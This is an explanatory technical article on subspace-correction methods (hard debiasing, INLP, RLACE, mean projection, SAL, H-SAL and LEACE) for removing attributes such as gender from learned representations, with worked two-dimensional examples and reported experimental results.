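# Removing unwanted attributes from learned representations by subspace correction

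## Attributes, subspaces and projections

Subspace correction is a family of methods for removing one unwanted property, such as a person's gender, from the numbers a neural network computes about an input, while leaving the rest of those numbers unchanged. If the property occupies only a few directions in a space of several hundred dimensions, the methods can edit only those directions. Researchers use them to make classifiers fairer, protect private information and find out which information a network uses.

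The numbers form a vector x, called the representation of the input (also its embedding or activation). A word, a biography or a chest X-ray becomes a list of perhaps 300 or 768 numbers, and inputs with similar content get similar lists. Other programs then use x instead of the original input. A small classifier might use x to predict a task label y, such as an occupation or a diagnosis. The attribute z is the property that somebody wants to remove from x.

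### Attributes nobody asked for

A network that learns from raw text or unlabelled images keeps whatever information helps with its training task, and gender helps to predict which words appear near each other. No single dimension holds gender, so it cannot be removed afterwards by setting one dimension to zero. Dev (2020) explains in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* that giving every word its own dimension would take about 100,000 dimensions. Representing the vocabulary in a few hundred saves space, but nobody can say what any one dimension stands for.

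Text can still reveal a person's gender after explicit indicators are deleted. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". They then trained classifiers to predict gender on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. A classifier given only which words occurred was 65.5% accurate, and a recurrent neural network was 68.2% accurate. Words such as "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender, and so many ordinary words correlate with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

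*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies image embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings instead of images to save storage and computing. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier invasive treatment. A classifier using only the embeddings detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.934. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of that score is expected because doctors use chest tubes to treat pneumothorax, and the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

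Learned representations can also encode demographics. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, fitted linear classifiers to embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, and got AUROCs of 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age group and 0.78 for race.

The biographies suggest that cleaning the input will not be enough. Retraining the network takes a lot of computation and is impossible for anyone who has only the vectors. Editing x after training avoids both problems. He and colleagues use a single affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. The hospital fits it once on labelled data and applies it to every embedding. The computation per embedding grows only in proportion to the embedding's length. Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021), who present *VERB*, a visual tool for exploring such edits, add that the techniques transfer easily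 because many systems use similar representations. Anyone who has the map can also compute exactly how far and in which direction it moves a given embedding.

### The linear subspace hypothesis

A direction is an arrow of length 1 from the origin. On graph paper, (1,0) points right and (0,1) points up. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by scaling and adding given directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two directions that are not on the same line give a plane.

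The idea that a social attribute might lie in such a subspace goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which studied 300-dimensional word vectors that the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News. Subtracting "woman" from "man" in these vectors gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king" or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

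Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated the difference between the two word vectors in each of ten gendered pairs, such as she and he or daughter and son. These differences were not parallel, so the pairs did not differ by a single shared gender vector. Words have several senses ("grandfather" can also mean to exempt from a new rule), and each pair has associations of its own. But when the researchers ran principal component analysis on the differences, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, a single direction accounted for most of the variation, and they took it as the gender direction. Ten random vectors showed no such dominant direction.

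Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, named the assumption and pointed out that nobody had tested it. They extended the method to remove nonlinear structure as well, tried five kinds of nonlinearity, and found no significant improvement over the linear version. This is decent evidence that the assumption holds for gender in word vectors of this type, but it doesn't settle how much of the attribute the subspace contains. Bolukbasi and colleagues assumed that it contains most of the gender information, whereas *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) makes the much stronger assumption that it contains all of it.

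The linear representation hypothesis is an empirical assumption that fails for some attributes. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form (networks represent all features as directions) from a weak one (they represent some features that way). Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral, which refutes the strong form. The weak form is so loose that hardly anything could refute it, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also notes that a linear classifier's ability to tell an attribute's values apart does not guarantee one consistent direction from one value to another. This matters most for edits that change the attribute's value instead of deleting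 it.

### Projection, worked in two dimensions

Suppose the attribute lies entirely along v = (1,0), and an input has the representation x = (3,2). The dot product v·x = 1×3 + 0×2 = 3 measures how far x extends along v, so the component of x along v is 3 times v, or (3,0). Subtracting it leaves (0,2). For any direction v of length 1 the rule is

x′ = x − (v·x)v

and for a subspace with several mutually perpendicular directions, one subtracts the component along each.

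In matrix form, the same edit is x′ = Px with P = I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. In this example, P has rows (0,0) and (0,1). P is a projection because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. It is completely described by its kernel, which contains the directions it sends to zero (here the horizontal axis), and its range, where the results lie (here the vertical axis). Because these two subspaces are perpendicular, P is an orthogonal projection, which moves each point to the nearest point of the range. For example, it moves (3,2) to (0,2), the closest point on the vertical axis.

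Even in this example, the points (3,2) and (7,2) both land on (0,2), so the projection also removes anything else that the horizontal direction carried. Bolukbasi and colleagues set out to reduce bias while keeping the embedding useful. Setting every vector to zero achieves only the first goal and doing nothing achieves only the second, so every edit in between is a compromise. An edit is called surgical if it does little damage to other information.

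A good compromise depends on how the data are distributed. We write μ for the mean of x and Σxx for its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For example, a cloud of points centred on the origin and leaning up to the right might have a Σxx with rows (2,1) and (1,1). The horizontal variance is 2, the vertical variance is 1, and the covariance of 1 makes the cloud lean.

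Σxz is the covariance between x and the attribute z, and Σxy is the covariance between x and the task label y. When z is 0 or 1, Σxz points along the line joining the means of the two groups. If the groups are equally large, with means at (−0.5,0) and (0.5,0), then Σxz = (0.25,0).

*LEACE* (2023) proves that the kernel of P must contain Σxz if no linear classifier is to do better than a constant guess at z, a condition called linear guardedness. In this example, the kernel must therefore contain the horizontal axis, but we can still choose the range. Instead of moving (3,2) horizontally to the vertical axis, P can move it to (2,2), on the diagonal line through (1,1). The matrix then has rows (0,1) and (0,1). This is an oblique projection, because its range is not perpendicular to its kernel. It hides the old horizontal coordinate just as thoroughly, since it sends every point at height 2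 to (2,2).

The oblique projection moves points less on average than the orthogonal one: the mean squared distance over the cloud is 1 instead of 2. The cloud leans, so a point's height helps predict its horizontal position. For a point at height 2, the best linear prediction is 2. The oblique projection sets the horizontal position to this prediction, while the orthogonal one sets it to 0.

Whitening the data determines the right direction for an oblique projection. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance and no two coordinates are correlated, which turns a tilted elliptical cloud of points into a round one. *LEACE* whitens the data, projects it orthogonally, and then undoes the whitening. The resulting projection is usually oblique in the original coordinates.

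### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues built on their gender direction, uses the plain orthogonal projection and adds a step. The projection part, "neutralize", subtracts the gender component from a word vector and rescales the result to length 1. It applies only to words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", so words that are gendered by definition, such as "father", keep their gender component. The team identified 218 of these gendered words using dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 in a vocabulary of three million.

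"Equalize" adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". In the original vectors, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and neutralizing "babysit" doesn't remove the part of that gap that lies outside the gender direction. Equalizing replaces both words' components outside the gender direction with their average, and places the words at equal distances on either side of zero along that direction.

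If gender is the horizontal axis, "grandmother" might be (0.8, 0.6) and "grandfather" (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.1, 0.7), and removing its horizontal part leaves (0, 0.7). For each new vector to have length 1, its horizontal part must be ±√(1 − 0.49), or about ±0.71. The new vectors are therefore (0.71, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0.7), and any neutralized word is equally far from both.

Equalizing also removes harmless differences. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of the verb in "to grandfather a regulation", a sense that "grandmother" lacks and that would be useful for a language model to keep.

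To test the result, they generated the 150 strongest "she is to … as he is to …" analogies and asked crowd workers to judge them. A majority of workers called 19% of the analogies stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word-vector quality changed by at most 0.4 points, so the edit did little damage to the vectors. The evidence that it removed gender bias is weaker than it looks, because the analogies measure bias along much the same direction that the edit deleted. Vargas and Cotterell cite later studies that still found gender in the edited vectors.

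### Removing an attribute, stopping its use, and fairness

"The representation no longer contains gender", "the model no longer uses gender" and "the decisions are fair" are three different claims, but it is easy to assume that each implies the next.

An embedding can encode an attribute that a classifier barely uses. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) subtracted the part of each embedding that an attribute linearly predicts, using 230,697 X-rays. They then retrained the diagnostic classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict from the embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered diagnostic accuracy by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.774), but removing it lowered accuracy by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes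 they tested.

Removing an attribute from a representation prevents a model from using it, but only if the removal covers that kind of model. *LEACE* argues that a model cannot use an attribute that no classifier can predict, provided the classifiers are expressive enough compared with the model. A linear edit therefore prevents linear models from using the attribute, but a deep network that processes the edited representation might still pick it up.

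Fairness concerns the decisions a classifier makes. In *Bias in Bios*, a classifier given names and pronouns correctly classified 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Deleting those words narrowed such gaps across occupations but did not close them. Results from editing the representation conflict so far. Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, and the differences in accuracy between sexes and between age groups did not shrink. Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age, then measured how often the classifier called sick patients healthy. With BiomedCLIP embeddings, the rate for patients under 40 was 0.167 above that of the largest age group before erasure and 0.054 above it afterwards. With RAD-DINO embeddings, the gap fell from 0.136 to 0.101. For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP rate went from 0.027 below the largest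 group's to 0.035 above it.

Part of the disagreement may come from the different metrics. Kim and colleagues compared AUROC within each group, which does not change when all of a group's scores shift by the same amount. Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed cutoff, and the same shift can change that count substantially.

Erasing an attribute may not improve privacy. Askari and Golnari also ran an attack to infer whether a patient's records were in the training data. On BiomedCLIP embeddings, with a small neural network as the classifier, the attack had an AUROC of 0.698 before erasure and 0.700 after.

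## Finding the subspace that carries an attribute

The worked examples above assumed that the attribute's direction was known. In practice, we have to estimate it from data, for example by comparing group averages or by training a classifier and using its weights. Two reasonable estimators can return quite different directions from the same vectors, and the choice between them largely determines whether deleting the estimated direction removes the attribute.

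### Word pairs

The oldest estimator, used in hard debiasing, takes the first principal component, or the first few, of the differences between paired word vectors, such as "he" minus "she". It needs only a short list of word pairs.

The weakness is that people have to think of the pairs. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used word vectors from GloVe, another word-embedding algorithm, and labelled the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning words by their position along the he–she direction. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After the difference vectors of ten hand-picked pairs were deleted, a classifier was still 80.7% accurate. Deleting ten directions learned from the labelled words instead reduced accuracy to 54.4%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* used the same ten pairs and reports that deleting up to ten principal components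 barely changed the accuracy. So even when the labels come from the he–she direction, much of the information that predicts them lies outside that direction.

### Group means and covariances

With labelled examples there is a simpler option. Average the vectors in each group and subtract one average from the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call the resulting edit Mean Projection. Deleting w gives both groups the same mean, which is what linear guardedness requires. An attribute with n values needs n − 1 such directions. A few extreme points can pull a mean away from most of its group, so they also proposed a version that uses a multidimensional median. This version has better worst-case guarantees, but the median is impractical to compute in 300 dimensions, so they recommend using the mean.

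Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends the idea to attributes with many values or continuous ones. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) apply singular value decomposition to the covariance matrix Σxz. This finds the direction in x and the direction in z whose components covary most, then the next such pair at right angles to the first, and so on. Each pair's singular value is the size of that covariance. SAL deletes the first k of the x directions.

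For a two-valued attribute, Σxz is a multiple of the difference in means, so SAL and Mean Projection should delete the same direction. On GloVe, however, deleting one SAL direction left gender accuracy unchanged, and deleting two reduced it to 50.2%. Centred data would have only one direction of nonzero covariance with gender, so the need for a second suggests that the computation used uncentred data. The first singular vector would then point mostly towards the overall mean, which carries little gender information.

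### Classifier weights and linear discriminant analysis

A linear classifier predicts z from the sign of w·x + b, where w is learned from labelled vectors. The vector w is called the normal vector because it is perpendicular to the boundary between the predicted groups. Logistic regression fits w to give the true labels a high probability. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side.

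Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) reaches a similar direction through a formula. It assumes that the groups form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, and looks for the direction in which the variance between groups is largest relative to the variance within them. For two groups the answer is

w = Σw⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σw is the covariance within the groups.

The best direction for predicting an attribute is generally not the best one to delete. In the leaning cloud from the previous section, Σxx has rows (2,1) and (1,1), and the group means are (−0.5,0) and (0.5,0). The difference in means is (1,0), but LDA returns a multiple of (1,−1). Height alone doesn't help predict the group, but it does help predict how far right a point lies, so subtracting it cancels some of the scatter and makes the groups easier to tell apart.

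Deleting the direction (1,−1) moves the group means to (−0.25,−0.25) and (0.25,0.25), which still differ. The best linear prediction explained 25% of the variance in z before the edit and explains 5% afterwards. Deleting (1,0) would have reduced the explained variance to zero.

Another problem with an SVM is that when a flat boundary can separate the groups, only the points on the outer surface of each group affect w, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out. The thousands of interior points don't, although they determine how well the next classifier will do.

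### Iterative nullspace projection

Since one classifier direction is not enough, Ravfogel and colleagues delete many. Their algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), runs as follows:

1. Start with P = I, which changes nothing.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict z from Px, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
3. Delete that direction by replacing P with (I − wwᵀ)P.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when a newly trained classifier does no better than always guessing the most common group.

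The nullspace of a linear classifier's weight vector w is the set of vectors x with w·x = 0, which the classifier cannot tell apart. Each round adds a new w perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the final matrix P is still an orthogonal projection and removes all of these directions together. On GloVe word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of gender classification from 100% to 49.3%.

Each round removes one dimension. In the leaning cloud, a first round with LDA as the classifier deletes the direction (1,−1) and a second deletes (1,1), which leaves nothing. Deleting only the horizontal direction would have been enough.

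The number of rounds INLP needs depends more on how it searches than on how many dimensions gender occupies. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the GloVe experiments and found that a single Mean Projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. This makes it hard to believe that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace, as Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their result.

INLP had raised the correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, while Mean Projection left it at 0.373. The same improvement appeared when the team added random projections after Mean Projection, so it had nothing to do with gender.

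### RLACE: a game between a projection and a classifier

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* searches for the whole subspace at once. Its method, RLACE, sets up a game in which the weights w of a linear classifier minimise a prediction loss, while an orthogonal projection P that deletes k directions maximises it:

min over w, max over P, of Σ loss(z, w·Px)

INLP optimizes only a classifier that predicts the attribute, then removes the direction the classifier finds. RLACE chooses the projection P to make the attribute hard to predict.

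With squared error as the loss and a one-dimensional attribute, the game's exact solution is to delete the direction Σxz. INLP's first step would instead delete Σxx⁻¹Σxz, the tilted direction from the cloud example. With the losses used for classification there is no formula, and searching over projections is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore allows P to be any such average, which is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. Such a P can shrink a direction without deleting it. The algorithm repeatedly takes a gradient step for w, takes one for P, and then moves P back to the nearest allowed matrix.

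On GloVe word embeddings, deleting one direction found by RLACE reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to almost 50%, which INLP had not achieved after deleting 20. On biographies encoded by the language model BERT, RLACE again needed to delete one direction, while INLP needed to delete about 100.

### When the probe relies on the wrong features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object to any use of a trained classifier, or probe, as a stand-in for the attribute. It was already known that a probe uses whatever helps it predict z, including features that merely correlate with z. They make the stronger claim that a probe uses these correlated features even when they don't improve its accuracy.

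In the most favourable case, some coordinates carry only the attribute, others carry only the task, and the attribute's coordinates alone are enough to predict the attribute perfectly. Even then, a maximum-margin classifier will provably put weight on the task coordinates if those coordinates happen to separate the groups among the points nearest the boundary.

An example with four points shows this. The horizontal axis is gender and the vertical axis is profession, with two women at (1,1) and (3,−1) and two men at (−1,−1) and (−3,1). The direction (1,0) separates women from men with a margin of 1. The direction (1,1), scaled to length 1, separates them with a margin of √2, so an SVM selects it. Removing the (1,1) direction moves the woman at (1,1) and the man at (−1,−1) to (0,0), which erases their professions. The other two move to (2,−2) and (−2,2), where their gender is still obvious.

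To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers only on examples with the same attribute value, so that the classifiers ignored the attribute from the start. A sound removal method should not affect such a classifier. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation between task and attribute.

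Stopping early did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used an artificial task in which the classifier had to detect number words and the attribute was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of examples. At the round where task accuracy first dropped, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

These experiments kept the task classifier fixed (Kumar and colleagues report a retrained version separately), whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain its last layer after the edit. But the original INLP results show a similar pattern. When INLP was used to remove the writer's dialect from representations of tweets, it lowered sentiment accuracy by 1 point if dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and by 17 points if 80% of the positive tweets came from one dialect group. Some of that loss is legitimate,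 since the classifier could no longer use dialect as a shortcut.

Mean differences and SAL partly answer the objection because they don't train a probe, so points near a boundary get no special weight. In the four-point example, the women's mean is (2,0) and the men's is (−2,0), so the difference lies exactly along the gender axis. This works because gender and profession are uncorrelated in the example. If most of the women in the sample were at (1,1), their mean would move up and the difference would tilt as well. *LEACE* also works from covariances and is vulnerable to the same problem.

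A variant of INLP deals with the correlation more directly by training the classifier in each round only on examples from one randomly chosen task class, such as nurses, so that profession cannot help predict gender. This variant needs task labels as well as attribute labels.

Two later methods mainly address a different complaint by Kumar and colleagues, that each projection shrinks the vectors and enough projections leave nothing. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network as the probe and moves each vector along the probe's gradient, towards its decision boundary. The direction can differ from one vector to the next, so the edit does not remove a whole dimension. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats INLP, which alternates between fitting a probe and deleting the direction it finds, as the same kind of game as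 RLACE, and replaces each deletion with a gradient step that makes the attribute harder to predict. Both methods still take their directions from a probe, so the worry about correlated features applies to them too.

Kumar and colleagues suggest using counterfactual examples, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute. This is similar to the original method of subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", but it uses whole texts instead of words. Like that method, it depends on how good and varied the pairs are.

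### Five estimators on the same data

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five estimators directly: logistic regression, LDA, the principal components of the group means, the covariance Σxz that SAL uses, and *LEACE*. They scored each subspace on four criteria:

- Retention is a probe's accuracy at the attribute inside the subspace.
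- Leakage is its accuracy outside the subspace, which is what remains after deletion.
- Purity is a probe's error rate on a second attribute inside the subspace. High purity means that the subspace holds little else.
- Interference is the error rate on that second attribute after deletion, so lower is better.

The experiments paired gender with profession in BERT vectors of the biographies, and speaker identity with phones (individual speech sounds) in vectors from HuBERT, a network trained on speech. One part of the data was used to estimate the subspace, a second to train the probes and a third to test them. The table gives leakage as a percentage.

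| Estimator | Gender | Profession | Phones | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 99.1 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 79.9 |
| Logistic regression | 98.7 | 63.8 | 85.6 | 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.0 | 63.0 | 86.0 | 63.6 |
| Group means | 58.2 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 54.3 |
| Covariance (as in SAL) | 58.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 54.4 |
| *LEACE* | 58.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 54.4 |
| Guessing the commonest value | 53.5 | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

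The two classifier-based estimators differ from the other three. Measuring retention alone would not have shown this difference, because gender was 99.1% to 99.3% readable inside all five gender subspaces. BERT stores gender redundantly, so a subspace can contain enough information for a probe to read gender while the rest of the vector does too. Naowarat and colleagues warn that many studies of how networks arrange a concept measured only retention.

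The estimators that removed more of the profession information also did more damage to the gender information. With the three estimators based on means and covariances, deleting the profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to about 15%. With the two classifiers, the error rate for gender was 0.8% after deletion, but most of the profession information remained.

*LEACE* matches the covariance estimator on leakage and interference, and matches LDA almost exactly on retention and purity. The cloud example shows why. The oblique projection there changes (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂) by subtracting x₁ − x₂ from the horizontal coordinate. It measures the attribute along LDA's direction, (1,−1), and corrects along the covariance estimator's direction, which is the difference in means, (1,0).

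None of the five did well on speakers. The 40 speakers used to estimate the subspace were different people from the 40 in the test. *LEACE* guarantees zero leakage only on the data it was fitted to.

### How many directions to remove

For an attribute with n possible values, the covariance Σxz has at most n − 1 independent directions, and any further directions that SAL deletes are arbitrary. To choose the number of directions k within that limit, Shao, Ziser and Cohen set a threshold α and stop at the first k for which the largest singular value is more than α times the (k + 1)th. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* recommends the smallest k that maximizes the classifier's loss. INLP has a built-in stopping rule.

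Speaker identity does not fit this scheme, because new speakers keep arriving. Naowarat and colleagues re-estimated the speaker subspace with *LEACE* on 1,172 people and varied its size. After they deleted 40 of the 768 dimensions, a probe identified new speakers with 39.7% accuracy. Its accuracy was 23.8% after they deleted 100 and 6.9% after they deleted 500. The phone error rate rose only from 12.4% to 17.1% over that range, but it reached 36.6% when they deleted 700. There is no natural stopping point, so someone has to decide how much speech recognition accuracy to give up.

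### Finding the subspace without attribute labels

All the estimators above need either attribute labels or somebody's list of pairs, and organisations often lack the labels for legal or privacy reasons. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use people's self-descriptions instead. Their method, H-SAL, encodes each self-description as a vector h, computes the covariance between x and h, and deletes the leading singular vectors, as SAL does. A self-description may mention a job title, a university and a native language, so one edit can cover several attributes.

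The assumption is that if descriptions covary with both x and z, they point to the part of x that carries z. This need not hold. A vector x could depend separately on z and on something unrelated that shows up in the description. H-SAL comes with a lower bound for well-behaved cases. If x correlates with h at a and h correlates with z at b, and the directions involved line up perfectly, the correlation between x and z is at least

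ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

or zero if that is negative. With a = b = 0.9 the bound is 0.62, but with a = b = 0.7 it is already zero. In the team's data, a probe could predict from someone's self-description whether they had a high reputation score with 62% to 73% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The link is probably too weak for the bound to say much, so the case for H-SAL rests on its results.

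For those, the team built a benchmark from four communities of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange: StackOverflow, Mathematics, SuperUser and English. The task was to predict whether users had rated an answer as helpful, given the question title and the answer text. The attributes were display name (in five clusters of similar names), gender (guessed from first names), country, reputation and level of activity. No user appeared in both the training and test data. The team measured the gap between groups in how often the classifier correctly recognised helpful and unhelpful answers, averaged over BERT and two larger language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

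H-SAL deleted 50 directions. On StackOverflow, it cut the gap between countries from 11.5 points to 2.0, while SAL with the true country labels cut it to 3.4. For display names, H-SAL cut the gap from 4.9 to 1.3, and SAL cut it to 2.0. Deleting 50 random directions never changed a gap by more than 2 points. Across the 20 combinations of attribute and community, H-SAL had the smaller gap in 13 and SAL in five, with two ties. H-SAL's clearest loss was on activity level in the English community, where it left a gap of 6.5 and SAL left one of 3.6.

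That count makes H-SAL look somewhat better than it is. H-SAL deleted far more directions than SAL did, and in all 20 combinations its task accuracy was 0.7 to 3.9 points lower than with no edit. When H-SAL deleted only five directions, SAL had the smaller reputation gap in all four communities, although H-SAL kept its lead on display names. The gender results are mostly noise. SuperUser had only 376 test answers with a usable first name, and the drop there from 11.6 to 10.4 is small compared with the 95% interval of about 4 to 22.

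The display-name result is the most interesting because it held in all four communities and at both settings. Shao and colleagues suggest that a label such as a name cluster or a country is a crude summary that misses many related cues in a profile. They measured task accuracy and the gap between groups, so it is unknown how much of each attribute a probe could still read from the edited vectors.

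## Deleting the subspace so that no linear classifier can read the attribute

Without training a linear classifier, we can tell whether one could read an attribute. A linear predictor of gender can do better than a constant guess exactly when men and women have different average representations. An edit therefore has to delete the directions in which the averages differ. Many edits do this, and the method called LEACE finds the one that changes the vectors least.

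### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor computes b + Wx from the representation x, giving a single score if there are two groups and one score per group if there are more. A loss function turns the score and the true group into a penalty, and training chooses b and W to make the average penalty small. A predictor with W = 0 gives everyone the same score, and the best such constant is the benchmark. For an attribute coded 0 or 1 that splits the sample evenly, the best constant under squared error is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.25.

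A representation linearly guards z if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two scores is never more than the average of its values at those scores. Squared error, the log loss used in logistic regression and the hinge loss used in SVMs are all convex. The number of wrong answers is not convex, so the definition does not cover it.

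Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) introduced guardedness in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, defining it only for log loss. They measure how far the best predictor's loss falls below the best constant predictor's, and call the data guarded if the drop is smaller than some chosen ε. *LEACE* extends the definition to all convex losses and requires the drop to be exactly zero. No representation can be harder to predict from than one that meets this condition, because a predictor can always ignore x and output the best constant.

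### Three equivalent conditions

*LEACE* proves that these three conditions are equivalent:

1. The representation linearly guards the attribute.
2. Every group has the same mean representation.
3. The covariance Σxz is zero.

Conditions 2 and 3 are the same fact in different notation. Let p be the share of the sample with z = 1. Then the average of xz is pμ₁, where μ₁ is the mean of that group, and so Σxz = pμ₁ − pμ. Since μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, this simplifies to

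Σxz = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

which is zero only if the two means are equal. With more than two groups, z becomes a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the group. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a note from one of the groups that developed LEACE, shows that each column of Σxz is then a product of the same kind, comparing one group with everyone else.

To show that condition 2 implies condition 1, suppose every group has the same mean μ. Any linear predictor then has an average score of b + Wμ within each group, because it is linear. Since the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every score in the group with b + Wμ therefore cannot increase the average loss. This replacement is the same for every group, so it gives a constant predictor that does at least as well as the original.

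For example, suppose a predictor gives half of the people with z = 1 a score of 0.2 and the other half a score of 0.8. Its average squared error on them is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. Giving them all a score of 0.5 reduces this error to 0.25.

The converse needs only one convex loss. If no linear classifier has a lower average log loss than the best constant guess, then Σxz must be zero. Logistic regression assigns z = 1 a probability q that depends on b + w·x, and the slope of its average log loss with respect to w is the average of (q − z)x. At the best constant guess, w is zero and q equals p, so the slope is pμ − pμ₁, which is −Σxz. If Σxz were not zero, a small step of w in its direction would lower the loss. *LEACE* gives a version of this argument for any number of groups.

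The paper adds another equivalent condition, that every linear predictor has the same average output in every group. Men and women therefore get the same average score from a linear hiring model applied to guarded vectors, though the share of each group that scores above a cutoff can still differ.

For a continuous attribute such as age, which has no groups to compare, the equivalence holds only for squared error. In that case, Σxz = 0 means linear regression cannot predict age better than the sample average does.

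### Which edits succeed

Suppose we apply an affine edit r(x) = Px + b. Adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance, and a matrix multiplication passes straight through it, so the covariance between the edited representation and z is PΣxz. The edit therefore produces linearly guarded data exactly when

PΣxz = 0

The matrix P has to send every column of Σxz, the cross-covariance between the representations and the attribute, to zero. In an experiment with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

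Deleting LDA's direction failed in the leaning cloud because it left a covariance of (0.125, 0.125) between the representation and the attribute, while the condition requires zero.

The condition PΣxz = 0 restricts the kernel of P but not its range. Mean Projection satisfies it for any two-valued attribute because it deletes the difference in means. SAL satisfies it if the covariance is centred and k is large enough to cover every direction with a nonzero singular value. Neither method was introduced with a proof of linear guardedness, but *LEACE* proves it for both. A matrix of zeros also satisfies the condition, so we need another criterion to choose an edit.

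### Deriving the smallest edit

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that satisfies PΣxz = 0 while minimizing the mean squared distance between r(x) and x. The derivation is easiest for a two-valued attribute, with μ = 0 and an invertible Σxx. We write g for Σxz.

Each coordinate of the edited vector is a weighted sum u·x of the old coordinates, and we can choose each coordinate's weights separately. The sum must be uncorrelated with z, which means u·g = 0. Subject to that, we want it to be as close as possible to the old coordinate xᵢ.

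Consider the score

s = gᵀΣxx⁻¹x

which is the best linear prediction of z, up to a scale factor. Its covariance with u·x is uᵀΣxxΣxx⁻¹g, which simplifies to u·g. So a weighted sum is uncorrelated with z exactly when it is uncorrelated with s. This turns the task into ordinary regression: predict xᵢ from s and subtract the prediction. What remains is the closest permitted sum, because any other choice adds a further difference that is uncorrelated with s and can only increase the distance.

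The regression coefficient is the covariance of xᵢ with s divided by the variance of s. For all coordinates together, the covariances form the vector ΣxxΣxx⁻¹g, which is just g. The variance of s is gᵀΣxx⁻¹g. Putting μ back for data that are not centred gives the formula for LEACE:

r(x) = x − g · (gᵀΣxx⁻¹(x − μ)) / (gᵀΣxx⁻¹g)

The fraction is a single number that measures how strongly x indicates one group or the other. The edit moves x along g by that amount. The scale of g cancels, so using the difference in group means for g gives the same edit as using the covariance. Fitting the edit requires only means and covariances, which can be accumulated batch by batch without storing the vectors.

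We solved for each coordinate separately, so giving some coordinates more weight in the distance would not change the answer. *LEACE* proves that the same edit is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, including the Mahalanobis distance, which measures movement in each direction relative to how much the data vary there.

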